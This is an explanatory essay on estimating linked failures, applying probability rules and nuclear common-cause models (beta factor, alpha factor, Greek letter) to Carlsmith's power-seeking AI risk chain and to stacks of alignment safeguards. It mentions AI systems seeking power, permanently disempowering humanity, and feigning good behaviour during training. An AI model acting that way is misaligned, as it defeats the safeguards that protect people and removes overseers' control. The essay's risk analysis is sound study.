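# Estimating linked AI failures: lessons from nuclear common-cause analysis and mispriced default correlation

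## What it means to estimate a chain of linked failures

Linked failures tend to happen together, because one makes another more likely or because both have the same cause. Estimating them means assigning a probability to the whole set happening, such as a machine and its backup both breaking down, or hundreds of borrowers missing their payments in the same year. Analysts can usually learn something about how often each failure happens by itself, but those rates don't determine how often the failures coincide, and when disasters are rare there are few examples to count. Many arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe run into this problem because they assign a probability to each of several steps and multiply.

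### When multiplying works

Multiplying separate probabilities gives the probability that several things all happen only if those things are independent, meaning that news of one does not change the probability of another. Two dice on tables in different cities are independent. The chain rule of probability theory needs no such assumption:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

P(A) is a marginal probability, the probability of A taken alone. P(B given A) is the conditional probability of B once A has happened. If the two events are independent, P(B given A) equals P(B), and the rule becomes the product of the two marginals.

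Suppose a house has two smoke alarms, and each fails to sound in one fire out of ten. Over 1,000 fires, the upstairs alarm fails in 100. If the alarms are independent, the downstairs alarm fails in a tenth of those 100, so both fail in 10 fires, or 1 percent. But suppose the owner bought both batteries on the same day and forgot about them, so that the downstairs alarm fails in six out of ten of the fires that the upstairs alarm misses. Both alarms then fail in 60 fires, or 6 percent. The downstairs alarm is no less reliable than before, because it still fails in 100 fires, 60 that the upstairs alarm missed and 40 among the other 900. An inspector who tested each alarm separately, however many times, would find the same one-in-ten failure rate in both cases.

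The shared batteries also reduce the number of fires in which at least one alarm stays silent, from 190 with independent alarms (100 plus 100, less the 10 counted twice) to 140. Positive dependence, where one failure makes another more likely, raises the chance that everything fails and lowers the chance that at least one thing fails. The shared batteries are therefore bad for a sleeping family, which needs only one alarm to sound, but they save money for a landlord who has to send an electrician whenever either alarm fails.

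The rule extends to any number of events, with each new factor conditioned on all the events before it: P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). Even when every pair of events is independent, multiplying their individual probabilities can give the wrong answer. For example, two fair coin tosses can produce three events: the first coin lands heads, the second lands heads, and the coins match. Each has probability 1/2, and any two are independent. But if both coins land heads, they must match, so all three events happen with probability 1/4, twice the 1/8 that comes from multiplying the individual probabilities.

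### Steps that must all happen

Estimates of AI catastrophe take two main forms. One is the AI risk chain, a list of steps that must all happen for the catastrophe to occur, with a probability for each. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) has become a standard reference for this approach. The philosopher Thorstad, a critic of this line of argument, treats it as a leading formulation in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Carlsmith, then at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, asked how likely it is that, by 2070, AI systems that people have lost control over will cause an existential catastrophe. By that he means, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. He split the path to catastrophe into six steps.

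| Step, by 2070 | Probability given all earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power, that make and carry out plans, and that model what power would do for those plans | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives exist to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
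| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5 percent and says he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not quite fit the six steps. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent without giving new figures for the separate steps.

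The middle column holds conditional probabilities, as Carlsmith indicates in the wording of each premise and in his explanation of the numbers. His 40 percent for step 5 is the chance that humanity permanently loses control, given that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. His overall estimate of the chance that AI systems disempower humanity is nearer 5 percent. If we assume for simplicity that no step can happen unless all the earlier ones have, the marginal probabilities of the six steps are the figures in the right-hand column. Multiplying those as if the steps were independent gives about 1 in 38,000, whereas the chain rule gives about 1 in 19.

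Carlsmith used the chain rule, which is valid however the steps depend on one another, so the objection that he "assumed independence" is mistaken. It is still an open question whether a person can estimate the conditional probabilities well. Judging step 5 properly requires imagining a world in which the first four steps came true and asking what else would be true there. Carlsmith does some of this. He gives step 4 a fairly high 65 percent because, if steps 2 and 3 hold, developers are probably building systems that would misbehave and that somebody finds tempting to release anyway. He also expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings before any trillion-dollar one. A world that reaches step 4 has therefore had its warnings and not responded adequately, which ought to make a good response at step 5 look less likely than it does now.

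Carlsmith himself warns that forecasters may find it hard to update on the earlier premises, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. Underestimates at several steps compound. If steps 3, 4 and 5 deserved 60, 80 and 60 percent instead of 40, 65 and 40, the total would be 14 percent, nearly three times his figure, though no step had moved by more than 20 points. He also worries that people may hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so that each additional premise lowers the product, and that the catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. People disagree about whether multiplying many steps generally biases estimates downward. Carlsmith replies that combining everything into a few premises can hide how many things have to go right (or wrong) for the conclusion to hold.

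As a check, he reworked the argument into three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. A version that runs through the ways of staying safe gave the same answer, but he doubts that either rewording is much of a test, since he was already used to thinking in his six steps. Low-end guesses for all the premises gave roughly 1 percent, and high-end guesses gave roughly 40 percent. His central estimate also drifted between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. Drawing the premises at random from ranges narrowed the spread somewhat, but he notes that this procedure misses certain correlations. This is a real weakness, because a forecaster who is too optimistic about step 3 may well be too optimistic about steps 4 and 5 for the same reason, and separate random draws let such errors cancel when they would actually add up.

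Catastrophe by this route requires all six steps, so it is avoided if any one of them does not happen. If the steps raise one another's probability more than a forecaster allowed, catastrophe is more likely than the forecast implied, and the chance that at least one step does not happen is correspondingly lower.

A different model is needed if any one of several conditions could cause the disaster on its own. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a disjunctive model and uses one by the AI researcher Nate Soares as its example. Its example of a conjunctive model, in which the conditions must all hold, is Carlsmith's argument. If the probability of each condition stays the same, positive dependence lowers the risk in a disjunctive model, because the conditions occur together more often and the chance that at least one occurs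 falls. A realistic model may need both structures, with disaster following if A and B hold together or if C holds. Carlsmith accepts that his total may leave out other routes to disaster, and calls an estimate built on his six premises a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070.

### Protections that must all fail

The other shape is the safeguard stack, in which any one of several protections would be enough to prevent harm, so harm requires all of them to fail. Engineers call this strategy defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse of AI and that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles.

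Layering safety techniques is appealing because several weak ones can together protect better than one strong one. A single technique that fails with probability 0.01 leaves a risk of 0.01. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 leave a risk of one in ten billion if their failures are independent and any one technique would suffice. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that the techniques always fail together, the risk stays at 0.1, ten times the risk with the single better technique.

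Real techniques fall between these extremes. Dung and Mai compared seven methods of alignment, meaning methods for getting AI systems to behave as their makers intend, against seven conditions under which a method might fail. They found that three methods that fit easily into current practice share most of their weaknesses: training on human ratings of a model's outputs, training on ratings from another AI, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. All three are vulnerable under five of the seven conditions, including when a model learns early on to feign good behaviour and when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Dung and Mai trace most of the overlap to the methods' common training pipeline.

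They are more hopeful about combining two other methods. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the patterns of internal activity associated with a concept such as honesty, and alters them. Each method covers most of the other's gaps, but they list both as vulnerable to the same condition, in which a model applies the wrong lesson from its training to new situations. To use invented numbers, if each method fails 6 percent of the time, multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of 0.36 percent. But if 5 of those 6 points come from the shared condition, and it defeats both methods whenever it arises, the joint rate is at least 5 percent.

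Dung and Mai offer no numbers of this sort. They reasoned through the table entry by entry and describe the analysis as highly exploratory. An entry records that a method might fail under some condition, but not how likely the condition is or how often the method then fails. The table can therefore show where independence is implausible, but it does not provide enough information to calculate a joint probability.

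The chain and the stack follow the same arithmetic. In both, the bad outcome requires every event in a set to occur, and positive dependence between the events makes that more likely. Errors tend to enter them differently, however. A developer can test each safeguard separately, obtain a marginal failure rate for each, and multiply the rates without considering dependence. Someone estimating a risk chain writes down conditional probabilities directly, so a reader cannot see whether those judgments neglect dependence.

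### What the marginals alone allow

Suppose an analyst knows the marginal probability of each event and nothing about how the events are linked. The joint probability still has limits. All the events together cannot happen more often than the rarest of them happens, which gives the ceiling. For the floor, add up the chances that each event does *not* happen. The chance that at least one of them fails to happen is no greater than that sum, so the chance that all of them happen is no less than one minus it. For n events with marginal probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

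max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n happen) ≤ the smallest of p₁ … pₙ

Some pattern of dependence attains each limit, so no one can tighten them without learning more about how the events are linked.

For likely events, the limits are close together. Two events with probabilities of 90 and 80 percent both happen between 70 and 80 percent of the time, and assuming independence gives 72 percent. For unlikely events, the limits are far apart and the independent figure is close to the lower one. Two failures with a probability of one in a thousand each coincide at most one time in a thousand and perhaps never, while assuming independence gives one time in a million. For Dung and Mai's ten techniques, the upper limit is a billion times the independent figure. The assumption does so much damage in safety work because, when each failure is rare, nearly all the possible error is in the direction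 of underestimating the risk.

Carlsmith's six percentages are conditional probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives a joint probability of 5.1 percent. If they were marginal probabilities, the joint probability could be anywhere from 0 to 40 percent. A full set of conditional probabilities determines the joint probability exactly, but the analyst still has to find a source for them.

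### Why reactors and mortgage securities

Nuclear engineering and mortgage finance both had to estimate how likely failures are to happen together, and both left a long record of the results. Reactor designers protect the core with duplicate pumps, valves and generators. Analysts had few joint failures to count, so they added explicit terms for shared causes to their models. The simplest is the beta factor, the share of a component's failure probability that comes from causes that disable the whole group. Banks pooled mortgages and sold the losses in slices. The safest slice loses money only if a great many borrowers default together, so its risk depends almost entirely on how strongly defaults are linked. Analysts commonly estimated that link with the Gaussian copula, a formula that joins separate default probabilities into one joint distribution. In 2007 and 2008 investors took heavy losses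 on slices with the highest credit ratings, and economists still argue about how much of the blame belongs to the formula. AI risk chains resemble reactor accidents in that there are very few events to count. They may also resemble the mortgage pools of 2006, because every step could depend on a single fact that nobody has yet observed, such as how hard alignment turns out to be.

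## How reactor analysts learned that backup systems fail together

A nuclear reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because the radioactive fragments in its fuel keep giving off heat that can melt the core. Engineers therefore install more equipment than the job requires, a practice called redundancy. A typical plant has several pumps for each vital flow of water, diesel generators in case the grid fails, and several channels of sensors and relays that can order an emergency shutdown, or scram, by driving control rods into the core. If three pumps each fail to start one time in a hundred, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together one time in a million.

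In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), then the US nuclear regulator, extended its single-failure rule to emergency power and core cooling (Wellock 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). The rule requires a system to keep working after any one component breaks. It does not protect against a cause that disables several backups at once, such as the tsunami that flooded most of the emergency generators at Fukushima in 2011.

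### Estimates too small to believe

Analysts had no commercial reactor meltdowns to count, so they tried to estimate the probability of one from failures they could count, such as pumps that did not start. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran the government's reactors at Hanford, proposed splitting a disaster into a chain of small malfunctions, estimating the probability of each, and combining the results. Within months the company found that it could not get realistic answers this way. Fault trees, which Bell Labs devised in 1962 for a missile programme, later gave such chains a standard form. Where two components must both fail, their branches meet at an "and" gate, and an analyst who assumes the failures are independent multiplies their probabilities.

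The AEC had a political reason to want these numbers. A 1957 study by Brookhaven National Laboratory had concluded that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people, and when Congress asked for an update in 1964, the projected harm was worse. The AEC hoped that a low probability would put that harm in context. From sparse operating records, the contractor Planning Research Corporation could conclude only that there would be at most one major accident per 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate combined judgment, failure data and diagrams of the plant's systems, and put the probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year of reactor operation.

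The regulatory staff found the estimates useless. Wellock observes that even at 10⁻⁸, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had just one accident. At 10⁻¹⁶, the average wait for an accident would be about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The highest estimate was 100 million times the lowest, but still only one 200,000th of the contractor's limit. The AEC did not publish the update.

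Multiplying failure probabilities quickly produces such small figures. If four systems each fail one time in 10,000 and are independent, the probability that all four fail is 10⁻¹⁶. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, writes that the AEC by then understood that the large error came from uncertainty in estimating common-cause accidents, in which several things fail for one reason. Bartel attributes the tiny numbers to the contractor, whereas Wellock describes them as a separate estimate, but the two agree on the range and how it was received.

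### Epler and the shutdown systems

The safety case for reactors soon came to depend more on redundant equipment. In 1966 experts realised that a molten core in the new, larger reactors might break through the containment building. General Electric proposed making the emergency cooling so redundant that no one would need to plan for a meltdown. Clifford Beck, an AEC adviser, objected that this neglected the value of having different kinds of independent defences, but an AEC task force endorsed the industry's approach.

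E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisory committee, argued in 1969 that the industry relied entirely on the shutdown system to protect the public. Disturbances that require a shutdown, such as a loss of feedwater, happened about once a year at each plant. He estimated that the shutdown system would fail about once in 1,000 demands, so a country with 1,000 reactors could expect one disturbance without a shutdown every year. His estimate allowed for causes that disable every channel together, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany. Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, credit him with the first article on dependent failures, in which he questioned the use of reliability calculations that counted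 only random failures.

The reactor vendors replied that the event was not credible. General Electric estimated its probability at 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser, called this "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". The AEC staff estimated the probability of scram failure at one in 1,000, roughly 400 billion times higher. Experts in three countries gave values between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

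The debate led the staff to adopt an informal goal of 10⁻⁶ for a major accident and 10⁻⁷ for any single route to one. Confirming a figure like 10⁻⁷ would have taken generations of operating experience. Direct evidence could still show that a figure was far too small, and the German relay failure was such evidence.

### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were sealing the openings where electrical cables passed through a wall into the reactor building. One of them used a candle to check for air leaks, and the flame lit the foam sealant. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. Those cables served pumps and valves that the designers had counted as separate protections, and Unit 1 lost its emergency core cooling systems.

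The scram still worked. Operators opened relief valves to lower the pressure so that condensate pumps, which were not part of the emergency equipment, could push water into the vessel. When they lost control of the relief valves for several hours, a small pump that normally serves the control rod drives kept some water flowing, and the core stayed covered.

Four months earlier, the regulatory staff of the AEC (1974) had reviewed the draft of a large new study of reactor risk and warned that a fire in a cable room might induce significant shared failures, which the draft did not appear to consider. The final version did analyse Browns Ferry, but Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, doubted its method. To estimate the chance that the fire could have led to a meltdown, the analysts assumed that a valve's failure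 time followed an exponential distribution, which they fitted to a single observed failure. The reviewers also noted that the operators had successfully improvised backups when the fire disabled planned ones. The study gave no credit for such adaptability because it could not quantify it, an omission that would tend to overstate the risk.

### Halfway between independence and total dependence

The new study was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work that January. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people over three years. They examined two plants in detail. They drew event trees forward from each initial fault and fault trees backward from each system failure, then added component failure data to both. The study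 became the model for probabilistic risk assessment.

Rasmussen's team allowed for the possibility that backups fail together. The NRC published an appendix to the study that covered "common mode failures", as shared failures were then called, and techniques for bounding them. The general method was to calculate the joint probability twice, once assuming the failures were independent and once assuming they always coincided, and to take the geometric mean of the two.

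Suppose that two valves each have a probability of 0.01 of being left closed after maintenance. If the errors are independent, the probability of both is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If they are completely dependent, so that whoever forgets one valve always forgets the other, it is 0.01. The geometric mean is the square root of the product:

√(0.0001 × 0.01) = √0.000001 = 0.001

This estimate is ten times the lower bound and a tenth of the upper bound. The team justified it by treating the unknown joint probability as lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the two bounds lie equally far from the centre of that curve, the centre corresponds to their geometric mean.

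The upper bound is sound because a joint probability can't exceed any of the separate probabilities. The midpoint has no such justification. It assumes a particular conditional probability, since a joint probability of 0.001 means that when one valve is closed, the other is also closed 10 percent of the time. For two components with the same failure probability p, the method always sets that conditional probability to the square root of p.

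| Failure probability of each component | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, if fully dependent | Geometric mean | Implied chance that the second fails once the first has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ | 0.032 | 32% |
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.1% |

The method assumes that the more reliable two identical components are, the weaker the link between their failures. This has no general engineering basis, since a more reliable pump may still share a power supply and a maintenance crew with the pump beside it. Samanta and Mitra showed in 1981 that as the individual failure probability falls, the lower bound falls sharply and lowers the estimate, so the method increasingly underestimates joint failure. It is therefore least accurate for highly reliable equipment, where shared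 causes matter most.

The method could also overestimate the chance of failure. One plant in the study had three backup lines for feeding water, two with electric pumps and one with a steam-driven pump, and an operator might leave the valves closed on all three after the monthly tests. The draft study put the chance of one such error at 10⁻² and the chance of all three at 3 × 10⁻⁵, after multiplying by a third because inspections might catch the error. The geometric mean of the bounds, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻², is 10⁻⁴, and a third of that is 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, which rounds to the study's figure.

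The AEC staff thought the estimate too high, so they considered what the operator would be doing. Someone who forgot the valves on the first electric pump might well repeat the mistake on the second, so the staff put the chance of that at one in ten. The steam-driven pump looked different and had a different test procedure, so they went back to about one in a hundred. Their result, 10⁻² × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, was a tenth of the geometric mean before any allowance for inspection. It was also a judgment, but readers could see what each factor stood for and dispute it. Even if theirs was the better estimate, the failure was a real possibility. At Three Mile Island in March 1979, the main feedwater pumps stopped and the auxiliary pumps delivered no water. Bartel attributes the auxiliary failure to an unauthorised maintenance procedure.

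### Where independence survived

According to the same staff review, the draft included a "failure-rate coupling". If a type of pump turned out to be less reliable than expected, the calculation raised the failure rate for all pumps of that type. But once the rate was set, it treated each pump's failure as independent of the others. The staff objected that identical components with the same design or manufacturing flaw can all fail at the same time. Shutdown systems had already had such failures, and the staff believed that leaving them out made the calculated failure probabilities for those systems too low.

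Earthquakes raised a similar problem. When the team lacked the information to judge whether equipment would survive an earthquake, it assumed that half of the equipment would fail. The staff pointed out that these failures might not be independent, because if one system is improperly designed, its backup may be too.

Assuming independence sometimes made the risk look too high. A boiling water reactor has two systems that can inject water at high pressure, and each is out of service for maintenance part of the time. Plant rules did not normally allow both to be out at once, but the draft combined their outage probabilities as if they could be. The staff estimated that correcting this would lower the joint failure probability by about a factor of six. They also thought the draft substantially overstated the overall frequency of core melt, mainly because it made pessimistic assumptions about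 how often pipe breaks and other accident triggers occur. Neglecting dependence therefore made some individual estimates too low, but this did not show that the total was too low.

All this concerned the August 1974 draft. Lewis and colleagues examined only the final report and still found its treatment of common-cause failure inadequate.

### The Lewis review

The NRC had appointed the seven reviewers in 1977, under the physicist Harold Lewis, after a congressman complained that the study had left a misleading impression of certainty. The square-root method had caused more controversy than any other statistical issue. Lewis and colleagues thought this was because the method was mathematically well defined, so critics could prove a fault in it, and not because it was especially important to the study's conclusions.

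The study used the example of three neighbouring control rods in a boiling water reactor that all fail to insert. The failure probability for one rod was about 10⁻⁴, so the lower bound, which assumes independent failures, was 10⁻¹². For the upper bound, it assumed that all three rods fail in 1 percent of the cases in which one does, which gives 10⁻⁶. The geometric mean of the two bounds is 10⁻⁹.

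The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower bound was absurdly low, and nothing suggested that the true value lay symmetrically between the bounds. A normal distribution instead of a lognormal one would have put the centre at the ordinary average of the bounds, about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or some 500 times higher. The upper bound was not a true limit either, since complete dependence would have given 10⁻⁴ and raised the geometric mean to 10⁻⁸.

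The reviewers thought lognormal curves were unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of two or three where the study used them to summarise actual failure data. They objected to using the curves where there were no data, because the value chosen between bounds a million times apart then depended only on the curve's shape.

They then compared the calculation with a direct count. In 659 reactor-years of experience, operators had once found a shutdown system inoperable during a test, at an American-designed reactor in Germany (apparently the failure that had worried Epler). That is a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. With monthly tests, a fault would go undiscovered for two weeks on average, so the chance that the system would be inoperable when needed was about 6 × 10⁻⁵, four to five times the study's estimate. A rate based on one event is very uncertain, but this one rests on a shared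 failure that actually happened.

The study gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of 5 either way. Lewis and colleagues judged that range too narrow but could not say how wide it should be. They blamed thin data, poor statistical procedures and shared failures, and noted that the square-root method had kept the uncertainty about the control rods out of the final results. They could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they still called the fault-tree method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever establish with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was far below the limit set by experience.

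Where data were lacking, the reviewers preferred a pair of bounds to a single number. They wanted the bounds to be narrow enough to be useful, and they wanted analysts to test them by varying the method and to carry the uncertainty through every later stage. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and warned against uncritical use of its absolute risk figures.

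Bounds avoid claiming more than the data support, but an engineer still has to decide whether to add a third pump or move the second one to another room. Rubel (1976) had asked in a draft paper why so much attention to shared failures had produced so few new analytical methods. Samanta and Mitra tried several distributions between the bounds and treated the spread of answers as a measure of the uncertainty, because without data no choice was easier to justify than another.

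The geometric mean could not account for evidence of dependence, because its only input was the failure probability of each component alone. If a plant logged a hundred pump failures, the fact that twelve had also taken out the neighbouring pump would not change the result. Analysts needed a separate measure of how strongly failures were linked that they could estimate from such a log, and the beta factor was an early attempt to supply it.

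## The beta-factor model and the models that replaced it

Karl Fleming proposed the beta factor in 1975. If each of two neighbouring pumps has failed 100 times, and 12 of those failures disabled both pumps at once, the beta factor (β) is 12 in 100, or 0.12. An engineer who finds one pump broken therefore has a 12 percent chance of finding that the same cause has broken the other.

Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, separates the root cause, which explains why a component failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several did. If two pump motors short-circuit, the root cause might be moisture and the coupling factor might be that both stand in the same damp room. To find coupling factors, he advises looking for similarities, such as a shared design, software, installers, maintenance staff, written procedures, or location.

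Beta covers only some kinds of dependence. The NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989), which Fleming helped to write, treats common-cause failures as the dependent failures whose causes the analyst has not already put into the fault tree. In Rausand's example, two pressure sensors both miss a dangerous rise in pressure. Solids may have plugged the pipe connection they share, or someone may have miscalibrated both. An analyst can draw each of these causes as its own branch of the tree. Beta represents the remaining causes, which are too many or too obscure to draw one by one. It also leaves out cascades, in which one pump's failure overloads the next, because the tree can usually represent those directly.

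### Why a third pump adds so little

Let Q be the probability that a component fails when the plant needs it. Fleming's model splits Q into (1 − β)Q, from causes that affect only that component, and βQ, from causes that fail the whole group. Two components both fail if a shared cause strikes, or if each happens to fail for its own reasons:

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If two pumps each fail one time in a hundred and β is 0.1, the probability that a shared cause fails both is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The probability that both fail independently is 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, nearly eleven times the 0.0001 obtained by assuming independence. With three pumps, the shared-cause term stays at 0.001 and the independent term falls to 0.009³, which is less than one in a million.

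| Pumps in the group | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 0.1 | Independence understates the risk by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100 | 100,000 |

If the pumps were independent, adding a third would make total failure a hundred times less likely. In Fleming's model, the third pump makes total failure about 7 percent less likely, and a fourth has almost no effect. The probability that all the pumps fail cannot drop below βQ, however many a designer adds. A stack of AI safeguards would have a similar floor if a single flaw in how developers trained them could defeat every layer.

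For these pumps, the *Reactor Safety Study*'s geometric mean gives nearly the same probability that both fail, 0.001. For pumps that fail one time in a million, a β of 0.1 gives 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the geometric mean, because Fleming's model keeps β fixed as each pump becomes more reliable. Whether β stays fixed for real pumps depends on what the manufacturer improved. Better bearings might leave a shared electrical fault as likely as before, in which case β would rise.

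The floor exists because Fleming's model allows only two sizes of failure, one component alone or the entire group, so a shared cause that disables two pumps disables every pump in the group, however many there are. The NRC noted in 1989 that shared causes in plant records often disabled only some of the redundant components. The agency still found the model reasonably accurate in some cases for groups of up to three or four, though it tended to overstate the risk slightly. For larger groups it generally overstated the risk by more.

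### Causes that take out part of the group

A more general model has to allow for failures of intermediate size. Take three pumps, A, B and C, and let Q₁ be the probability that one particular pump fails alone, Q₂ the probability that one particular pair fails and the third pump survives, and Q₃ the probability that one cause fails all three. Pump A can fail alone, with B, with C, or with both, so its total failure probability is:

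Q = Q₁ + 2Q₂ + Q₃

The beta-factor model sets Q₂ to zero. The multiple Greek letter model allows it to be nonzero by adding a parameter for each further component that a cause might fail. Beta becomes the probability that a failure's cause also fails at least one other component. Gamma (γ) is the probability that a cause that has failed two components also fails a third, and delta (δ) is the probability that a cause that has failed three also fails a fourth.

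| Exactly these components fail from one cause | Group of three | Group of four |
|---|---|---|
| One particular component | (1 − β)Q | (1 − β)Q |
| One particular pair | ½β(1 − γ)Q | ⅓β(1 − γ)Q |
| One particular trio | βγQ | ⅓βγ(1 − δ)Q |
| All four | not applicable | βγδQ |

The fractions appear because a component has several possible partners. In a group of three, pump A could fail with B or with C, so each pair gets half of the probability that A fails with exactly one other. For a group of any size m, the probability that exactly k particular components fail together is:

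Qₖ = ρ₁ρ₂…ρₖ(1 − ρₖ₊₁)Q ÷ C(m − 1, k − 1)

Here ρ₁ is 1, ρ₂ is β, ρ₃ is γ and so on, and ρₘ₊₁ is 0. C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the other k − 1 components that fail.

Setting γ and δ to 1 gives Fleming's model again, with its floor. But suppose that, in a group of three, only half of the causes that fail a second pump also fail the third, so that γ is 0.5. With Q at 0.01 and β at 0.1, the probability that a shared cause fails all three pumps is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0005, half of what the beta-factor model gives. In a group of four where γ and δ are both 0.5, the probability that a shared cause fails all four is 0.00025. Each added pump therefore lowers the chance of total failure, though by much less than it would if the pumps failed independently.

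The beta-factor model is pessimistic about a system that needs one working channel out of three, but it can be too optimistic about one that needs two, because some shared causes disable only two channels. Rausand describes a system of three channels that fails if any two fail. The probability that a shared cause disables it is 3Q₂ + Q₃. With γ at 0.5, Q₂ is 0.00025 and Q₃ is 0.0005, which gives 0.00125. The beta-factor model, with the same Q and β, gives 0.001. In both models, a tenth of each channel's failures come from shared causes. In the Greek letter model, some of those causes disable two channels instead of three, so there are more shared failures in total, and any of them disables this system.

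According to the NRC, analysts in an international benchmark exercise on common-cause failures used the multiple Greek letter model more than any other. Its parameters are hard to estimate rigorously from plant records, however, largely because they describe component failures, while plants record events. For example, when one cause breaks two pumps, the plant records a single event even though two components failed.

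The alpha-factor model therefore starts with events. Alpha-k (αₖ) is the probability that a failure event in the group involves exactly k components. The alphas for a group add up to 1. They convert to joint probabilities through the total failure probability of one component:

Qₖ = (k ÷ C(m − 1, k − 1)) × (αₖ ÷ αₜ) × Q, where αₜ = α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ

The sum αₜ is the average number of components that fail in an event. For a group of two, the conversion to Fleming's parameter is:

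β = 2α₂ ÷ (α₁ + 2α₂)

In the log of the two pumps, each pump failed 100 times, including 12 times together with the other. The log therefore contains 88 events for each pump alone and 12 with both, or 188 in all. So α₂ is 12 ÷ 188, or about 0.064, and the formula converts this back to the β of 0.12. An analyst who mistook 0.064 for β would estimate the shared failure probability at about half its true value.

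This conversion applies when a plant tests all the components of a group at about the same time. The estimates change if the tests are staggered, for example if the crew tests one pump this week and its partner two weeks later. *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) therefore treats the two schemes separately, and it describes the alpha-factor model as one of the standard choices in American nuclear plants. The beta-factor model is still in use, however. Rausand calls it the most commonly used common-cause model, and it is a preferred model in IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems.

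### Shocks that may or may not be fatal

The binomial failure rate model treats shared failures as the result of occasional shocks to the whole group, such as a voltage surge or a spell of extreme humidity. When a shock hits, each component fails with probability p, independently of the others. The number of failures from one shock therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of biased coin tosses.

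Analysts who first used the model found that it tended to underestimate the chance that many components would fail together. With p at 0.5, for example, every added component halves the chance that a shock disables all of them. They added a second kind of shock, called lethal, which fails every component for certain. If ordinary shocks occur with frequency μ, lethal shocks occur with frequency ω, and each component fails for its own reasons with probability Qᵢ, then the probabilities in a group of m components are:

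Q₁ = Qᵢ + μp(1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹

Qₖ = μpᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, for k from 2 to m − 1

Qₘ = μpᵐ + ω

The table compares three versions of the same equipment. In each, shared causes or shocks contribute 0.001 to the failure probability of a single component, as they did for the pumps above. The middle column assumes only ordinary shocks (μ = 0.002, p = 0.5). The right-hand column attributes a fifth of the 0.001 to lethal shocks (μ = 0.0016, p = 0.5, ω = 0.0002).

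| Components in the group | Shared cause fails all: beta factor | Ordinary shocks only | With lethal shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.0004 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.000125 | 0.0003 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.000008 | 0.000206 |

Lethal shocks bring the floor back, at ω instead of βQ. For a system with many backups, the estimated failure rate then depends almost entirely on ω, the frequency of events severe enough to defeat all of them, and a plant may run for decades without such an event.

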